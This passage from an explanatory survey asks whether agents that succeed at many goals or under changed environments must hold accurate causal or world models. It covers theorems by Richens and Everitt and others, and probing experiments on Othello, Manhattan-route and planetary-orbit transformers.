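| Cifuentes, two-sequence goals | No randomness, full sight, $\delta$ below 1/2 | All transition probabilities | Order $\log N/N$ |
| Nayebi, full sight | Low regret on average | Transition probabilities, on average | Order $1/\sqrt N$ plus order $\delta$ |
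| Nayebi, partial sight | Low average regret against $K$ lotteries | Probabilities of observable outcomes | Mean squared error at most $2\delta + 1/(4K^2)$ |
| Nayebi, memory | Low average regret on even-odds bets | Different memories where a clear bet reverses | Regret grows with the share of merged cases |
| Yamin and colleagues | Near-optimal in every environment, with no labels | Different memories where the right actions differ | Overlap at most proportional to the shortfall |
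| Lu and colleagues | No randomness, $\delta$ below 1/2 on goals about one transition, true probability known | That transition's probability | Order $1/N$ plus order $\delta$ |
| Khetarpal and colleagues | No randomness, low regret on most goals, independent failures | Probabilities for usable actions | Order $1/\sqrt N$, with larger errors exponentially unlikely |
| Harwood and colleagues | Optimal for one reward, full sight, no memory or randomness | $\log_2 m$ bits per state, for $m$ actions | Exact |

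No theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish states that its goals never test. Nayebi states this limit explicitly, and Dalla Riva's separation condition implies the same for percepts.

The theorems that recover probabilities avoid this limit as the original theorem does, by using goals designed to test each probability. They can cover agents that act at random, see only part of their environment or are good at only some goals, but they still assume that an agent's goals together depend on everything that matters.

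## Does coping with changed environments require causal knowledge?

In most of these theorems the agent's goals vary while the transition probabilities stay fixed. An agent may also have to pursue one goal while its environment changes. For example, a firm that sets prices to maximise profit has to work out how a shift in supply or demand affects its costs and customers. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent that copes with enough changes of this kind must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment.

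Some changes in the environment are equivalent to a new goal. Suppose a drought makes every pool one step saltier, and a frog has to pick a pool from memory. Its eggs will now do well only in pools that used to be fresh. If the frog fed well only in fresh pools before the drought, choosing a remembered pool for its eggs is now the same problem as choosing one for feeding was then. Other changes alter one feature of the world and require the frog to work out how the other features change as a result, which it never has to do when only its goal changes.

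### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Suppose that duckweed and fresh water tend to go together. Ten typical pools look like this:

| | Duckweed | No duckweed |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 3 | 1 |
| Salty | 1 | 5 |

If we leave aside common causes, the table fits both earlier explanations equally well, that fresh water lets duckweed grow and that duckweed freshens the water.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about such a world into three levels. The first, *association*, covers what one observation indicates about another. Three of the four pools with duckweed are fresh, so a frog that sees duckweed should put the chance of fresh water at 75%, whichever story is true. The second, *intervention*, covers what happens if someone changes something. If a keeper plants duckweed on a random pool, the chance that its water is fresh is 75% if duckweed freshens water, but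 stays at 40% if fresh water instead helps duckweed grow. The third, *counterfactuals*, covers what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different, such as whether a fresh pool with duckweed would have been fresh without the duckweed.

A *causal model* is enough to answer questions at the first two levels. It consists of a diagram showing which variables directly affect which others, and the probability of each variable's values given the values of its direct causes.

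### What the theorem says

In Richens and Everitt's setting, the agent observes some or none of the variables in its environment and makes a single decision. Its payoff $U$ depends on the decision and on some of the variables. The changes are *local interventions*, each of which replaces a variable's value with a function of that value. Setting salinity to "fresh" is a local intervention, and so is the drought that raised it by one step. Richens and Everitt avoid interventions that make one variable depend on another, because these presuppose part of the causal diagram. They allow mixtures, in which each of several local interventions has a known probability.

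The agent knows which intervention $\sigma$ applies and responds with a policy $\pi_\sigma$. Its regret must never exceed $\delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi_\sigma] \ge \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi_\sigma^*] - \delta \quad \text{for every } \sigma,$$

where $\pi_\sigma^*$ is the best policy under that intervention. If $\delta = 0$, the agent's policies determine the causal diagram and all the probabilities for every variable upstream of the payoff. If $\delta$ is small, they determine each probability to within an error roughly proportional to $\delta$. This holds for almost all environments. The exceptions are finely tuned, for instance because some variable affects how widely the payoff varies but not its average.

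Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find low-regret policies under such changes for any payoff that depends on the modelled variables. An agent that copes with every such change while pursuing one goal therefore has the information it would need to pursue many others. A sufficiently varied environment, like varied goals, can push an agent towards an accurate model.

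Richens and Everitt illustrate this kind of change with a doctor who moves to a new ward, where all the patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. The doctor has to judge who is at high risk without first experimenting on them. The theorem implies that the doctor can do this reliably only by knowing roughly how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another.

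### How choices reveal causes

Suppose a frog has to decide what to hunt in a pool it can't see. It scores 1 for hunting fly larvae if the water is fresh, 1 for hunting brine shrimp if the water is salty, and 0 otherwise. A keeper clears all the duckweed from the pool. The chance $p$ that the water is fresh is 40% if duckweed has no effect on it, and 1 in 6 if duckweed freshens it. The frog should hunt shrimp in either case, so we can't tell from its choice whether duckweed freshens the water.

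An observer can learn more by blending two interventions. With probability $q$ the keeper clears the duckweed, and otherwise the keeper flushes the pool with fresh water. The frog knows $q$ but not which of the two happened. The chance of fresh water is now $qp + (1-q)$, and the frog should switch from larvae to shrimp when this falls to one half, which happens at

$$q = \frac{1}{2(1-p)}.$$

If the frog switches at $q = 5/6$, the observer can infer that $p = 2/5$. If it switches at $q = 3/5$, then $p = 1/6$.

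The observer then repeats the test with a keeper who plants duckweed instead of clearing it. If planting makes larvae the better choice, the keeper has to blend it with salting the pool, so that the frog has a reason to switch:

| Intervention | If duckweed has no effect on water | If duckweed freshens water |
|---|---|---|
| Clear duckweed | 40% fresh, switch at 5/6 | 17% fresh, switch at 3/5 |
| Plant duckweed | 40% fresh, switch at 5/6 | 75% fresh, switch at 2/3 |

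Duckweed affects the water only if the two interventions lead to different probabilities.

An imperfect frog may switch a little early or late. If its regret is at most 0.05 on every blend, the observer's estimate after clearing will be between 37% and 43% under the first story and between 12% and 21% under the second. The observer can tell the two stories apart until the permitted regret reaches about 0.16. Less regret is enough to hide a weaker link. If clearing the duckweed lowered the chance of fresh water only from 40% to 38%, a regret of 0.05 would be enough. This is why the diagram that Richens and Everitt recover may leave out weak causal links.

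These tests don't show whether the water affects the duckweed. A frog doesn't need to know this if it never sees duckweed and duckweed has no effect on the water. But suppose the frog sees the surface of the pool before it chooses. The keeper makes the water fresh with probability $r$ and salty otherwise, then lets any duckweed respond. If fresh water favours duckweed as strongly as the table suggests, a frog that sees duckweed should hunt larvae when $r$ is above 18%, and a frog that sees none should do so only when $r$ is above 77%. If duckweed doesn't respond to the water, both thresholds are 50%.

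The full proof works backwards from the payoff. The observer knows the payoff function, so they first recover the probabilities of the variables that affect the payoff directly, then those of their causes, and so on up the diagram. The observer chooses each intervention so that only one probability is unknown at a time.

The theorem also limits what training can achieve. A frog that has watched a million undisturbed pools knows the table of fresh and salty pools almost perfectly, but the table fits both stories. No method of learning from those observations alone can guarantee low regret after a keeper intervenes. The frog needs either experience of altered pools or a further assumption about how causes work. Richens and Everitt make the same point about image classifiers and other systems that engineers train under one set of conditions and use under another.

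### Decisions that change the world

Neither larvae nor shrimp alter the salinity of the pool, which fits the theorem's assumption that the agent's decision has no effect on any variable that in turn affects the payoff. Classifying an image also fits this assumption, but steering a robot and most of what we ordinarily call acting do not. Richens and Everitt expected that the assumption only simplified the proof.

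In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) prove a version of the result for tasks where the agent's decision can affect its payoff through other variables. Their earlier workshop paper, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (2025), gives the example of an AI-controlled sprinkler. The agent knows the month, which affects the chance of rain. It is rewarded if the grass is wet and penalized for using the sprinkler, so its decision affects the payoff partly through the grass.

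In the workshop version, the observer must already know which variables the decision directly affects, and with what probabilities. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether the agent leaves the sprinkler off because rain is likely or because the sprinkler barely wets the grass. The method then recovers how the rest of the environment works, such as how likely rain is in each month. It therefore shows that the agent has causal knowledge of its surroundings, but assumes the immediate effects of the agent's own actions. It also requires the agent to be optimal under every intervention, and Ceriscioli and Mohan left the case of agents with some regret to later work.

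### How much the agent is told

The LessWrong post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* objects that the agent in the theorem receives a description of each intervention from outside the world. Real agents must use their senses to work out what has changed. One of the researchers behind the theorem replied that coping with an unknown change is strictly harder than coping with a known one, so any agent that can cope with unknown changes must also have the causal model.

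The reply is correct, but it covers few agents. A frog that can't see the pool and doesn't know whether the keeper has flushed it with fresh or salt water will do badly in at least one of the two cases, however well it understands ponds, so the theorem implies nothing about what it knows. An agent without labels can have low regret only where its observations reveal the change in time, the situation Yamin and colleagues study in their work on memory. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026), in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, describe how such an agent could use a causal model. For instance, a delivery rover in a new place could assign probabilities jointly to its current state and to the possible changes, such as lower friction or worse visibility, and update both as it drives. This shows that causal knowledge is useful to such an agent, but not that it is necessary.

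The agent must also do well under a very wide range of changes, because mixtures of local interventions can produce any probability distribution over the variables. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to have learned correspondingly less, though they don't prove how much less. For example, an animal whose pools change only in saltiness may never need to know what duckweed does.

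The LessWrong post also criticises the term "world model" because the observer chooses which variables to ask about. Asking a person about sodium intake and blood pressure would produce a different causal diagram from asking the same person about dietary habits and life expectancy, and the person need not think in terms of either. *Math for AI safety* (2026) also notes that the theorem does not establish whether the agent represents the model internally, and that recovering the model takes unlimited exact queries.

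### Why new goals demand less

Richens and colleagues compare the two theorems and conclude that coping with new environments requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. Their reason is that the same transition model can fit either causal direction between two variables, such as water and duckweed.

Suppose each hop lands the frog in a pool drawn at random from the ten in the table. Its transition model contains four probabilities, such as 30% for a fresh pool with duckweed and 10% for a fresh pool without. These probabilities are the same under both stories, so the best policies for every goal are too. A frog can therefore be perfect at every goal, however deep, without knowing which variable causes the other, and this lack of knowledge would first show when the keeper arrives.

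The example depends on what the frog itself can do. If it could eat all the duckweed in a pool, the transition model would have to include the result, and the water would be fresh afterwards in 40% of cases under one story and 17% under the other. A frog with suitable goals would then have to distinguish the two stories. In Nayebi's more precise version, if choosing an action counts as an intervention, the transition probabilities that an observer recovers from a capable agent answer questions at Pearl's second level, but only about the agent's own actions. So the extra knowledge needed to cope with a changing world concerns interventions that the agent can't carry out itself, such as those of keepers, floods and plant diseases.

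### What would have happened otherwise

Knowing exactly what every action does does not guarantee knowledge of the third level, counterfactuals. Nayebi proves that the transition probabilities do not in general determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

Two worlds can have the same transition model but differ in what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. Suppose that in both worlds, pushing a door opens it with probability one half, and so does pulling it. In the first world, the door is sometimes jammed, so neither action would work, and sometimes free, so both would. In the second, a loose bolt always blocks exactly one of the two actions. The jam or the bolt resets at random before every attempt. If a robot pushes and the door stays shut, pulling would certainly have failed in the first world and certainly have worked in the second.

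To answer the question, the robot would need a model of the hidden factors behind each outcome and of how the same factors affect both actions. Nayebi notes that the difficulty disappears if every action has only one possible result. Otherwise, the robot can achieve its goals as well as possible without learning the answer, because every policy has the same chance of achieving every goal in both worlds. The answer matters only when someone looks back at the failed attempt, for example to decide whether the robot was wrong to push.

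## When does learning many tasks recover the hidden variables behind the data?

Most of the results so far assume that someone has listed the world's variables in advance. A learner that starts from raw data has no such list. Photographs of ponds, for example, record the colour of each pixel but not the salinity of the water. Salinity affects which plants grow and which insects gather, so it affects the right answers to many questions about the photographs. A network that learns to answer enough of these questions might develop an internal quantity that tracks salinity, even though its training data included no salinity measurements.

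### Why sharing a representation saves data

Baxter (2000), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, considered a learner that faces a stream of related tasks, such as recognising one handwritten character after another. Every one of these tasks becomes easier if a first step straightens and centres the image. The learner therefore looks for a first step that suits all its training tasks, and adds a separate second step for each. For features computed by a neural network, the number of examples it needs per task grows in proportion to

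$$a + \frac{b}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of tasks, $a$ reflects how many examples a task would take if the learner already had the right features, and $b$ measures how large a range of features it has to search. If $a=20$ and $b=10{,}000$, a learner with one task needs about 10,000 examples, while a learner with 1,000 tasks needs about 30 of each.

Baxter also proved that if features work well on enough training tasks, they will probably work on new tasks from the same source. In one experiment, Baxter and a colleague trained a measure of similarity on 400 Japanese characters and then used it to learn 2,600 others.

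Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes (2015), in *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning*, split the learner's excess error into the error from learning the shared representation and the error from learning the predictor each task applies to it. The first part vanishes as the number of tasks grows, even if each task has few examples.

Neither result implies that the shared representation is true. The excess error is the gap between the learner's error and that of the best combination it could have chosen, and Maurer and colleagues stress that their bounds hold however badly that best combination performs. They hold even if every representation open to the learner mixes up salt and heat. Even if the true representation is available, a false one may give the same answers on every task.

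### A feature that no task uses

Suppose a pool has three hidden variables, salinity, temperature and depth, and each task is to compute a weighted sum of them. The training tasks have the weights (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0). For a pool with the values (2, 5, 3), the right answers are 2, 5 and 7. A learner that represents this pool as (2, 5, 0) gets all three right, as does one with any other number in the last place. More training tasks wouldn't help if they all gave depth a weight of zero, and the learner would have to guess the answer to a new task that required the depth.

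Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, turn this into a general definition of task diversity. Training tasks are diverse if every representation that does nearly as well as the true one on average in training also does nearly as well on the worst new task:

$$\text{worst shortfall on a new task} \le \frac{\text{average shortfall in training}}{\nu} + \epsilon.$$

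A larger $\nu$ means more diverse tasks. In the example, the representation without depth has no shortfall in training but a large one on the new task, so no positive $\nu$ works unless $\epsilon$ is also large.

When tasks are weighted sums, the condition is that their weight vectors span the whole space of hidden variables. Having many tasks does not guarantee this. The three vectors above span only two dimensions, because the third is the sum of the others. The vectors (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1) span all three. For the same pool, the tasks with these weights have the answers 7, 8 and 5. Half of $8+5-7$ is 3, which is the depth, although no task measures depth alone. The spanning condition is a linear analogue of Dalla Riva's separation condition.

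Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, calculate how much a learner gains from diverse tasks. Suppose that the data consist of $d$ raw numbers, that $k$ hidden features determine the answers, and that the learner has $n_1$ examples of each of $T$ earlier tasks and $n_2$ of a new one. Its error on the new task is then of order

$$\frac{dk}{n_1T}+\frac{k}{n_2}, \qquad\text{compared with}\qquad \frac{d}{n_2}$$

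if it learns the new task from scratch. With 1,000 raw numbers, three features and 100 earlier tasks of 1,000 examples each, 100 examples of the new task give an error of about 0.06, leaving aside constant factors. Learning from scratch would take nearly 17,000 examples to do as well.

Du and colleagues assume that the earlier tasks cover all the features about equally, and that the earlier data vary in every direction in which the new data vary. If all the training pools were equally deep, the learner couldn't learn to recognise depth, even from tasks that depended on it.

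Real tasks probably cover features unequally. Cai, Chakraborty and Kpotufe (2026), in *The Geometry of Multitask Learning*, show that the feature the tasks use least determines how fast a learner can find all the features. In their example, all tasks but one depend only on a first feature, and the last depends only on a second. With $d$ raw inputs and $n$ examples per task, the error in the recovered features is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 means missing a feature entirely. With 100 raw inputs and 10,000 examples per task, the error is about 0.1 whether there are ten tasks or a thousand, because only the last task provides any information about the second feature. Once the tasks outnumber the examples per task, adding tasks that use the first feature makes the second harder to find, because they add noise.

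In Dalla Riva's theorem, rare needs count fully for agents with enough percepts, but a learner with limited data may never discover the features those needs depend on.

Cai and colleagues also describe how a natural method can find the wrong features. The method fits each task separately and looks for directions that the fitted weights have in common. But depending on how the inputs are distributed, the errors in these fits can be larger in some directions than in others, and the method may then find the wrong features however many tasks it has. Rescaling the fits so that their errors are equally large in every direction fixes this.

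### When correct probabilities reveal a hidden position

*Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning* (Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel, 2024) proves a theorem about recovering hidden variables, for agents that gather noisy evidence over time. The hidden state is a point with $D$ coordinates. The agent receives a series of noisy observations of this point, transformed by a function that never gives two points the same signal. Each task is to decide which side of a straight boundary the point is on. The agent counts as optimal only if it gives the correct posterior probability for every task, not just the likelier answer.

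If there are at least $D$ tasks, their boundaries face in directions that span the $D$-dimensional space, and there is some noise, then the agent's internal state must encode the best estimate of the hidden point. For example, suppose $D=2$ and, after several glimpses, the remaining uncertainty is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1 in every direction. An agent gives a probability of 84% that $x_1 > 0$ and 16% that $0.6x_1+0.8x_2>0$. Its estimate must then be about one standard deviation above the first boundary and one below the second, which puts it at about $(0.1, -0.2)$.

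A probability of 84% means that the estimate lies one standard deviation on the "yes" side of the boundary, so $x_1=0.1$. A probability of 16% puts it one standard deviation on the "no" side, so $0.6x_1+0.8x_2=-0.1$. Only the point $(0.1, -0.2)$ fits both. If the network's output follows one of the usual S-shaped curves, a linear function of its internal activity can approximately recover this estimate.

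The theorem needs noise because without noise an optimal agent would always answer 0% or 100%, which reveals the side of the boundary but not the distance from it. The theorem builds the need for exact probabilities into its definition of an optimal agent, whereas Wentworth's theorem derives that need from the tasks, so the result is less surprising than it sounds. Two probabilities that depend on two coordinates in different ways are enough to work out both coordinates. An agent that only has to choose the likelier side in each task needs far less information.

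Vafidis and colleagues also consider agents that are not quite optimal. If the errors on different tasks are independent, they largely cancel, and the error in the recovered point shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ tasks. But errors caused by a single misconception that affects every task would not cancel.

The theory was tested by training small recurrent networks and transformers to do all the tasks at once. For two hidden variables, a linear decoder was fitted to the networks' activity in three quarters of the space and tested in the remaining quarter. In recurrent networks, it typically accounted for 96% of the variance in the hidden variables. Noise would have limited even a perfect agent to about 98%. Decoding worked badly when there were fewer tasks than hidden variables. In transformers, it became almost perfect as soon as there were as many tasks as variables,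 while in recurrent networks it improved more gradually when there were many variables.

Another of their experiments is a problem for the argument from many goals. A recurrent network had to report either which of two quantities was larger or whether their sum was above zero, and a signal indicated which task to do on each trial. The network developed a separate one-dimensional memory for each task, apparently holding the difference for one and the sum for the other, and the experimenters could not decode the two quantities from its activity. A network that did both tasks at once would be expected to encode both quantities, because the two tasks' boundaries span the plane. This network could pursue both goals, but its internal picture changed with the goal, as defenders of interface theory suggest ours might.

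The theorem therefore depends on the premise that the same internal representation is used for every goal. Vafidis and colleagues suggest that brains meet this premise because circuits that have learned a task keep solving it in the background while the animal does something else, but they don't test this hypothesis in their networks.

Earlier experiments with images gave similar results. In *On the Relationship Between Disentanglement and Multi-Task Learning*, Maziarka, Nowak and colleagues (2021) generated ten random tasks for each of three sets of artificial pictures. Networks that learned all ten tasks together typically separated the hidden factors better, by standard measures, than networks that learned one task or none. Separating the factors improved performance on some sets of pictures but not on others.

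### Recovering a map of the world

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, used the map coordinates of 5,075 cities as hidden variables that are easy to inspect. Transformers received only code numbers for cities and the answers to seven kinds of geometric question, such as how far apart two cities are or whether two lines between cities cross.

A linear function could recover the cities' coordinates from most networks that had learned only one kind of question. This is consistent with the diversity condition, because the distance to Paris and the distance to Tokyo are different functions of a city's position, so a single kind of question can count as thousands of tasks. Learning several kinds made the map more prominent. In the network that learned all seven, a world map appeared along the main directions in which its activity varied, without any fitting to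 the true coordinates.

Park then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic. After further training on distances to these cities, the network could answer distance questions about them but not the other six kinds. When it was trained on angles instead, it improved on every kind of question. So a network can contain an accurate map of every city it has studied and still fail to add a new city in a way that works for all its tasks.

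### Removing the freedom to mix

Even diverse tasks leave some freedom in how a learner represents the hidden variables. Instead of salinity $s$, temperature $t$ and depth $d$, it could store $u=s+t$, $v=s-t$ and $d$. Any weighted sum of the original variables is also a weighted sum of these, so the learner does equally well on every task. Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* that sufficiently varied linear tasks fix the representation only up to an invertible linear mixing. The learner then has the right information, but may have no single internal quantity that represents salinity.

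Their main theorem removes this freedom when each task depends on only a few of the variables. The learner has to fit every task perfectly while using no more components than the task truly requires. The mixed representation then fails on two of the following three types of task:

| The task depends on | Components used out of $s, t, d$ | Components used out of $u, v, d$ |
|---|---|---|
| Salinity and temperature | 2 | 2 |
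| Temperature and depth | 2 | 3 |
| Salinity and depth | 2 | 3 |

The theorem requires that, for every variable, the tasks that don't use it collectively use all the others. The three types in the table meet this condition. If salinity and temperature always appeared in the same tasks, nothing would favour separating them. The weights must also vary freely from task to task. If tasks always gave salinity and temperature equal weight, a single component for $s+t$ would be simpler than the two true variables. Under these conditions, and with infinitely many tasks, the learner recovers the true variables except for their order and scale.

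In tests on computer-generated pictures of three-dimensional shapes, Lachapelle and colleagues replaced the strict limit on components with a penalty for using more of them. For some strengths of the penalty, the method separated the hidden variables well, even when these were strongly correlated. A standard technique that assumes the variables are independent did much worse on strongly correlated ones. The researchers did not solve how to choose the right penalty strength without knowing the true variables. Accuracy on new data is little help in choosing it, because mixed and separated representations can predict equally well.

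Separate variables still have a practical advantage. In a simulation where only 5% of the features mattered for a task, a learner with few examples did better with separated features than with mixed ones, provided its training favored using few features. The difference disappeared when examples were plentiful.

It is less clear that the recovered variables are the true ones regardless of the tasks. Lachapelle and colleagues say that the true representation depends partly on the task and on what the practitioner finds interpretable. In the theorem, the agent recovers $s$ and $t$ rather than $u$ and $v$ because the tasks are simpler in terms of $s$ and $t$. An agent whose tasks were simpler in terms of $u$ and $v$ would recover those instead.

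### Models that only have to predict values

Research on planning has produced a similar account of how goals constrain models. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, consider agents that plan with an explicit transition model. Such an agent uses its model to work out how good the next state is likely to be, so the model can be wrong about the probabilities as long as it gets these averages right. If rewards are known, a model $\hat P$ is *value equivalent* to the environment for a set of policies and a set of value functions $v$ if

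$$\sum_{s'} \hat P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s') = \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

for every state $s$, every function $v$ in the set and every action $a$ that one of the policies takes there. (For policies that randomise, only the average over their actions has to match.)

Suppose that an action takes a robot to its charger, the kitchen or a cupboard:

| Model | Charger | Kitchen | Cupboard | Average value if only the charger is worth 10 | Average value if only the kitchen is worth 10 |
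|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 5 | 3 |
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2 | 3 |

Model A is good enough if only the charger has value, and model B if only the kitchen does. Only the true probabilities work for both value functions. But combining the charger function with one that values the kitchen and the cupboard equally would not have ruled out model A, because the three probabilities add up to 1. As with the pools, the value functions have to differ in enough independent ways.

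Adding policies or value functions can therefore only shrink the set of adequate models. When every policy and every function is included, only the true model is left. But an agent rarely needs all these functions, so Grimm and colleagues concluded that a model of limited capacity should leave out whatever doesn't affect planning.

Real value functions aren't arbitrary, since they come from rewards. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm et al., 2021) requires only that a model give each policy its correct long-run value. Several models can meet this requirement even if it covers every policy. Suppose that the kitchen and the cupboard both give no reward, and that every action in either leads straight back to the start. The two rooms then have the same value under every policy, so the model can divide the probability between them in any way. A goal of reaching the kitchen would remove this freedom,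 so requiring correct values for many policies is no substitute for requiring them for many goals.

### Serving many goals without the true probabilities

All these results compare an agent with a perfect standard, such as the correct posterior or the true values. If the agent only has to do at least as well as certain alternatives, one predictor can serve a huge range of goals without outputting the true probabilities.

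Suppose two kinds of day are equally common, with a 90% chance of rain on one and a 10% chance on the other. A forecaster who can't tell them apart always forecasts 50%. This forecast is *calibrated*, because it rains on half the days with that forecast. Someone who has only the forecast can't do better than to treat it as the true probability, whatever their payoffs.

Now suppose that all rival decision-makers rely on a barometer unrelated to the two kinds of day. It rains on half the days with a high reading and half the days with a low one. For any payoffs that depend on the rain, a person who uses the 50% forecast does at least as well as every rival, although the forecast is off by 40 percentage points every day.

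Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021) call such a predictor an *omnipredictor*. An omnipredictor is defined for a class of rivals and a class of loss functions, which specify how bad each mistake is. For each of these loss functions, some simple way of acting on the omnipredictor's predictions does nearly as well as the best rival. Gopalan and colleagues prove that a *multicalibrated* predictor is an omnipredictor for a wide class of convex loss functions. Multicalibrated roughly means that the predictor's forecasts are calibrated within every group of cases that the rivals can pick out. For example, the 50% forecast is calibrated both among days with a high reading and among days with a low one.

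The forecaster still loses a lot compared with someone who knows which kind of day it is. With the randomly priced rain tickets from earlier, the average regret is $\tfrac12\times0.4^2=0.08$, or 8% of the prize. But this loss matters in competition only if some rival can tell the two kinds of day apart. In that case the 50% forecast would no longer be multicalibrated, and the forecaster would also have to distinguish the two kinds of day.

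The guarantee covers many goals, but only those that depend on the same outcome. A rain forecast, for example, doesn't help someone whose goals depend on the wind. Even among goals that depend on the same outcome, adding more doesn't by itself make the forecast more accurate. Natural selection also favors animals that do better than their competitors, even if they fall short of a perfect agent, so how accurate it makes them depends on what those competitors, including new mutants, can detect.

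## Do trained neural networks that succeed at their tasks have accurate world models?

Most of the theorems so far describe agents that are close to optimal on goals chosen to test every relevant feature of the world. Few trained neural networks meet either condition, but experimenters can control what a network has to do and then look inside it. If the argument from many goals is right, a network that succeeds at a narrow task may have a poor world model, in which case it should do badly when its task changes.

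### Finding a board inside a network

The best-known early evidence comes from Othello, a game in which two players place discs on a board of 64 squares. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained networks to predict the next move from the list of moves so far. The networks never received a picture of the board, but the researchers worked out the position of the discs from the networks' internal activity. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the test with seven language models and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy.

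*Probing* means fitting a simple function to a network's activity and checking that function on new situations. To show that the network uses the information found this way, a researcher still has to edit the activity and see how the output changes.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, retested two of the original Othello networks, one trained on championship games and the other on artificially generated ones. The two had performed similarly on earlier tests. Openings that lead to the same board should allow the same continuations, but the championship network usually failed to treat them alike. When the researchers forced unexpected moves, the championship network failed immediately, while the other kept playing almost perfectly. Strong players ignore most legal moves, so a network can largely predict their games without learning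 what follows from the moves they ignore.

### Directions without a map

Vafa and colleagues' main example was a street map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. Each training example gave an origin, a destination and a list of turns, and the network had to predict the next turn. One network learned from shortest paths, one from shortest paths after random changes to the lengths of streets, and one from random walks. The experimenters then introduced detours by replacing some of the network's turns with random legal ones:

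| Training routes | Taxi's location found by probe | Compression score | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% detours | Valid routes, 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 91% | 10% | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Altered shortest paths | 92% | 5% | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 50% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The compression score tests whether a network accepts the same continuations after two different routes to the same place, when the final destination is also the same. A network with a perfect map would score 100%. The first network scored 10%, although 97% of its routes between new pairs of places were the shortest possible.

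Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. It contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. When they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

These networks had many goals in one sense, since the intersections allow about 21 million pairs of origin and destination. But a taxi that always takes the shortest path never has to recover from a wrong turn. Each turn has only one possible result, so a network could score perfectly on every trip regardless of what it would do off its route. Handling a detour is therefore a new task. But a random walk can continue along any street, so to predict random walks well, a network must learn all the legal turns at every intersection.

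The random walks also formed the largest training set, with 91 million routes against 2.9 million shortest paths. Size alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because the middle network had 31 million routes and as many parameters as the random-walk network, yet did no better than the shortest-path network.

Vafa and colleagues concluded that even the random-walk network was far from recovering the street map, but Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside that network and found an accurate map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could identify the intersection from the network's activity with at least 90% accuracy. The network also uses this map to choose moves. When they replaced the activity pattern for the taxi's current intersection with the pattern for another, from which a different move would reach the destination, the network chose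 the right move for the new intersection in 93% of 200 cases. It did so in only 8% of cases when the edit used random intersections, and never without the edit.

Its mistakes came from losing track of the taxi's position. The patterns for thousands of intersections overlap, so when the signal for the current position is weak, the pattern for a wrong intersection can become the strongest. The signal was especially weak when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such situations made up 0.1% of training but 5.4% of a test with longer trips. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal throughout, success under heavy detours rose from 63% to 72%, and the compression score from 52% to 69%.

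Failure on a new task is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that a network has a bad map. But narrow training did produce bad maps. In networks trained on the two kinds of shortest path, Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 13% and 17% of intersections, respectively, to the same standard, though both networks represented the rough direction of the destination. Vafa and colleagues' probe had located the taxi 91% of the time in the first of these networks, so conclusions from probing depend a good deal on the choice of probe and pass mark.

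The training task also influenced the good map. Intersections with the same legal turns have similar activity patterns, as one would expect if a network separates states by how much their differences matter for its task. This limits the errors caused by confusing two intersections, because a turn that is legal at one is often legal at the other.

### Orbits without forces

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested how a network adapts to new tasks. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions in ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variance in new systems.

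The researchers then trained it further to predict the gravitational force between a planet and its sun. Under Newton's law, this force depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}.$$

After the network had received 1% of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test with thousands of systems, a program searched for the formula that best fitted the network's predictions. It found a different formula for each of five samples, including $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not depend on distance. A simple method with access to the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

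Orbits can be predicted without knowing the forces involved, as Johannes Kepler did with ellipses before Newton explained why planets follow them. A planet's mass also has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so the network did not need to represent that mass for its original task. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two force values from every test system in the further training. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses and again got a nonsensical law.

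Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame part of the failure on the format of the data. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, with nothing to indicate which symbols were neighbours. Liu and colleagues trained new networks on continuous coordinates and varied how many past positions they could see. The table gives the share of variance in each quantity that a linear probe could recover:

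| Past positions visible | Forces | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | about 90% |
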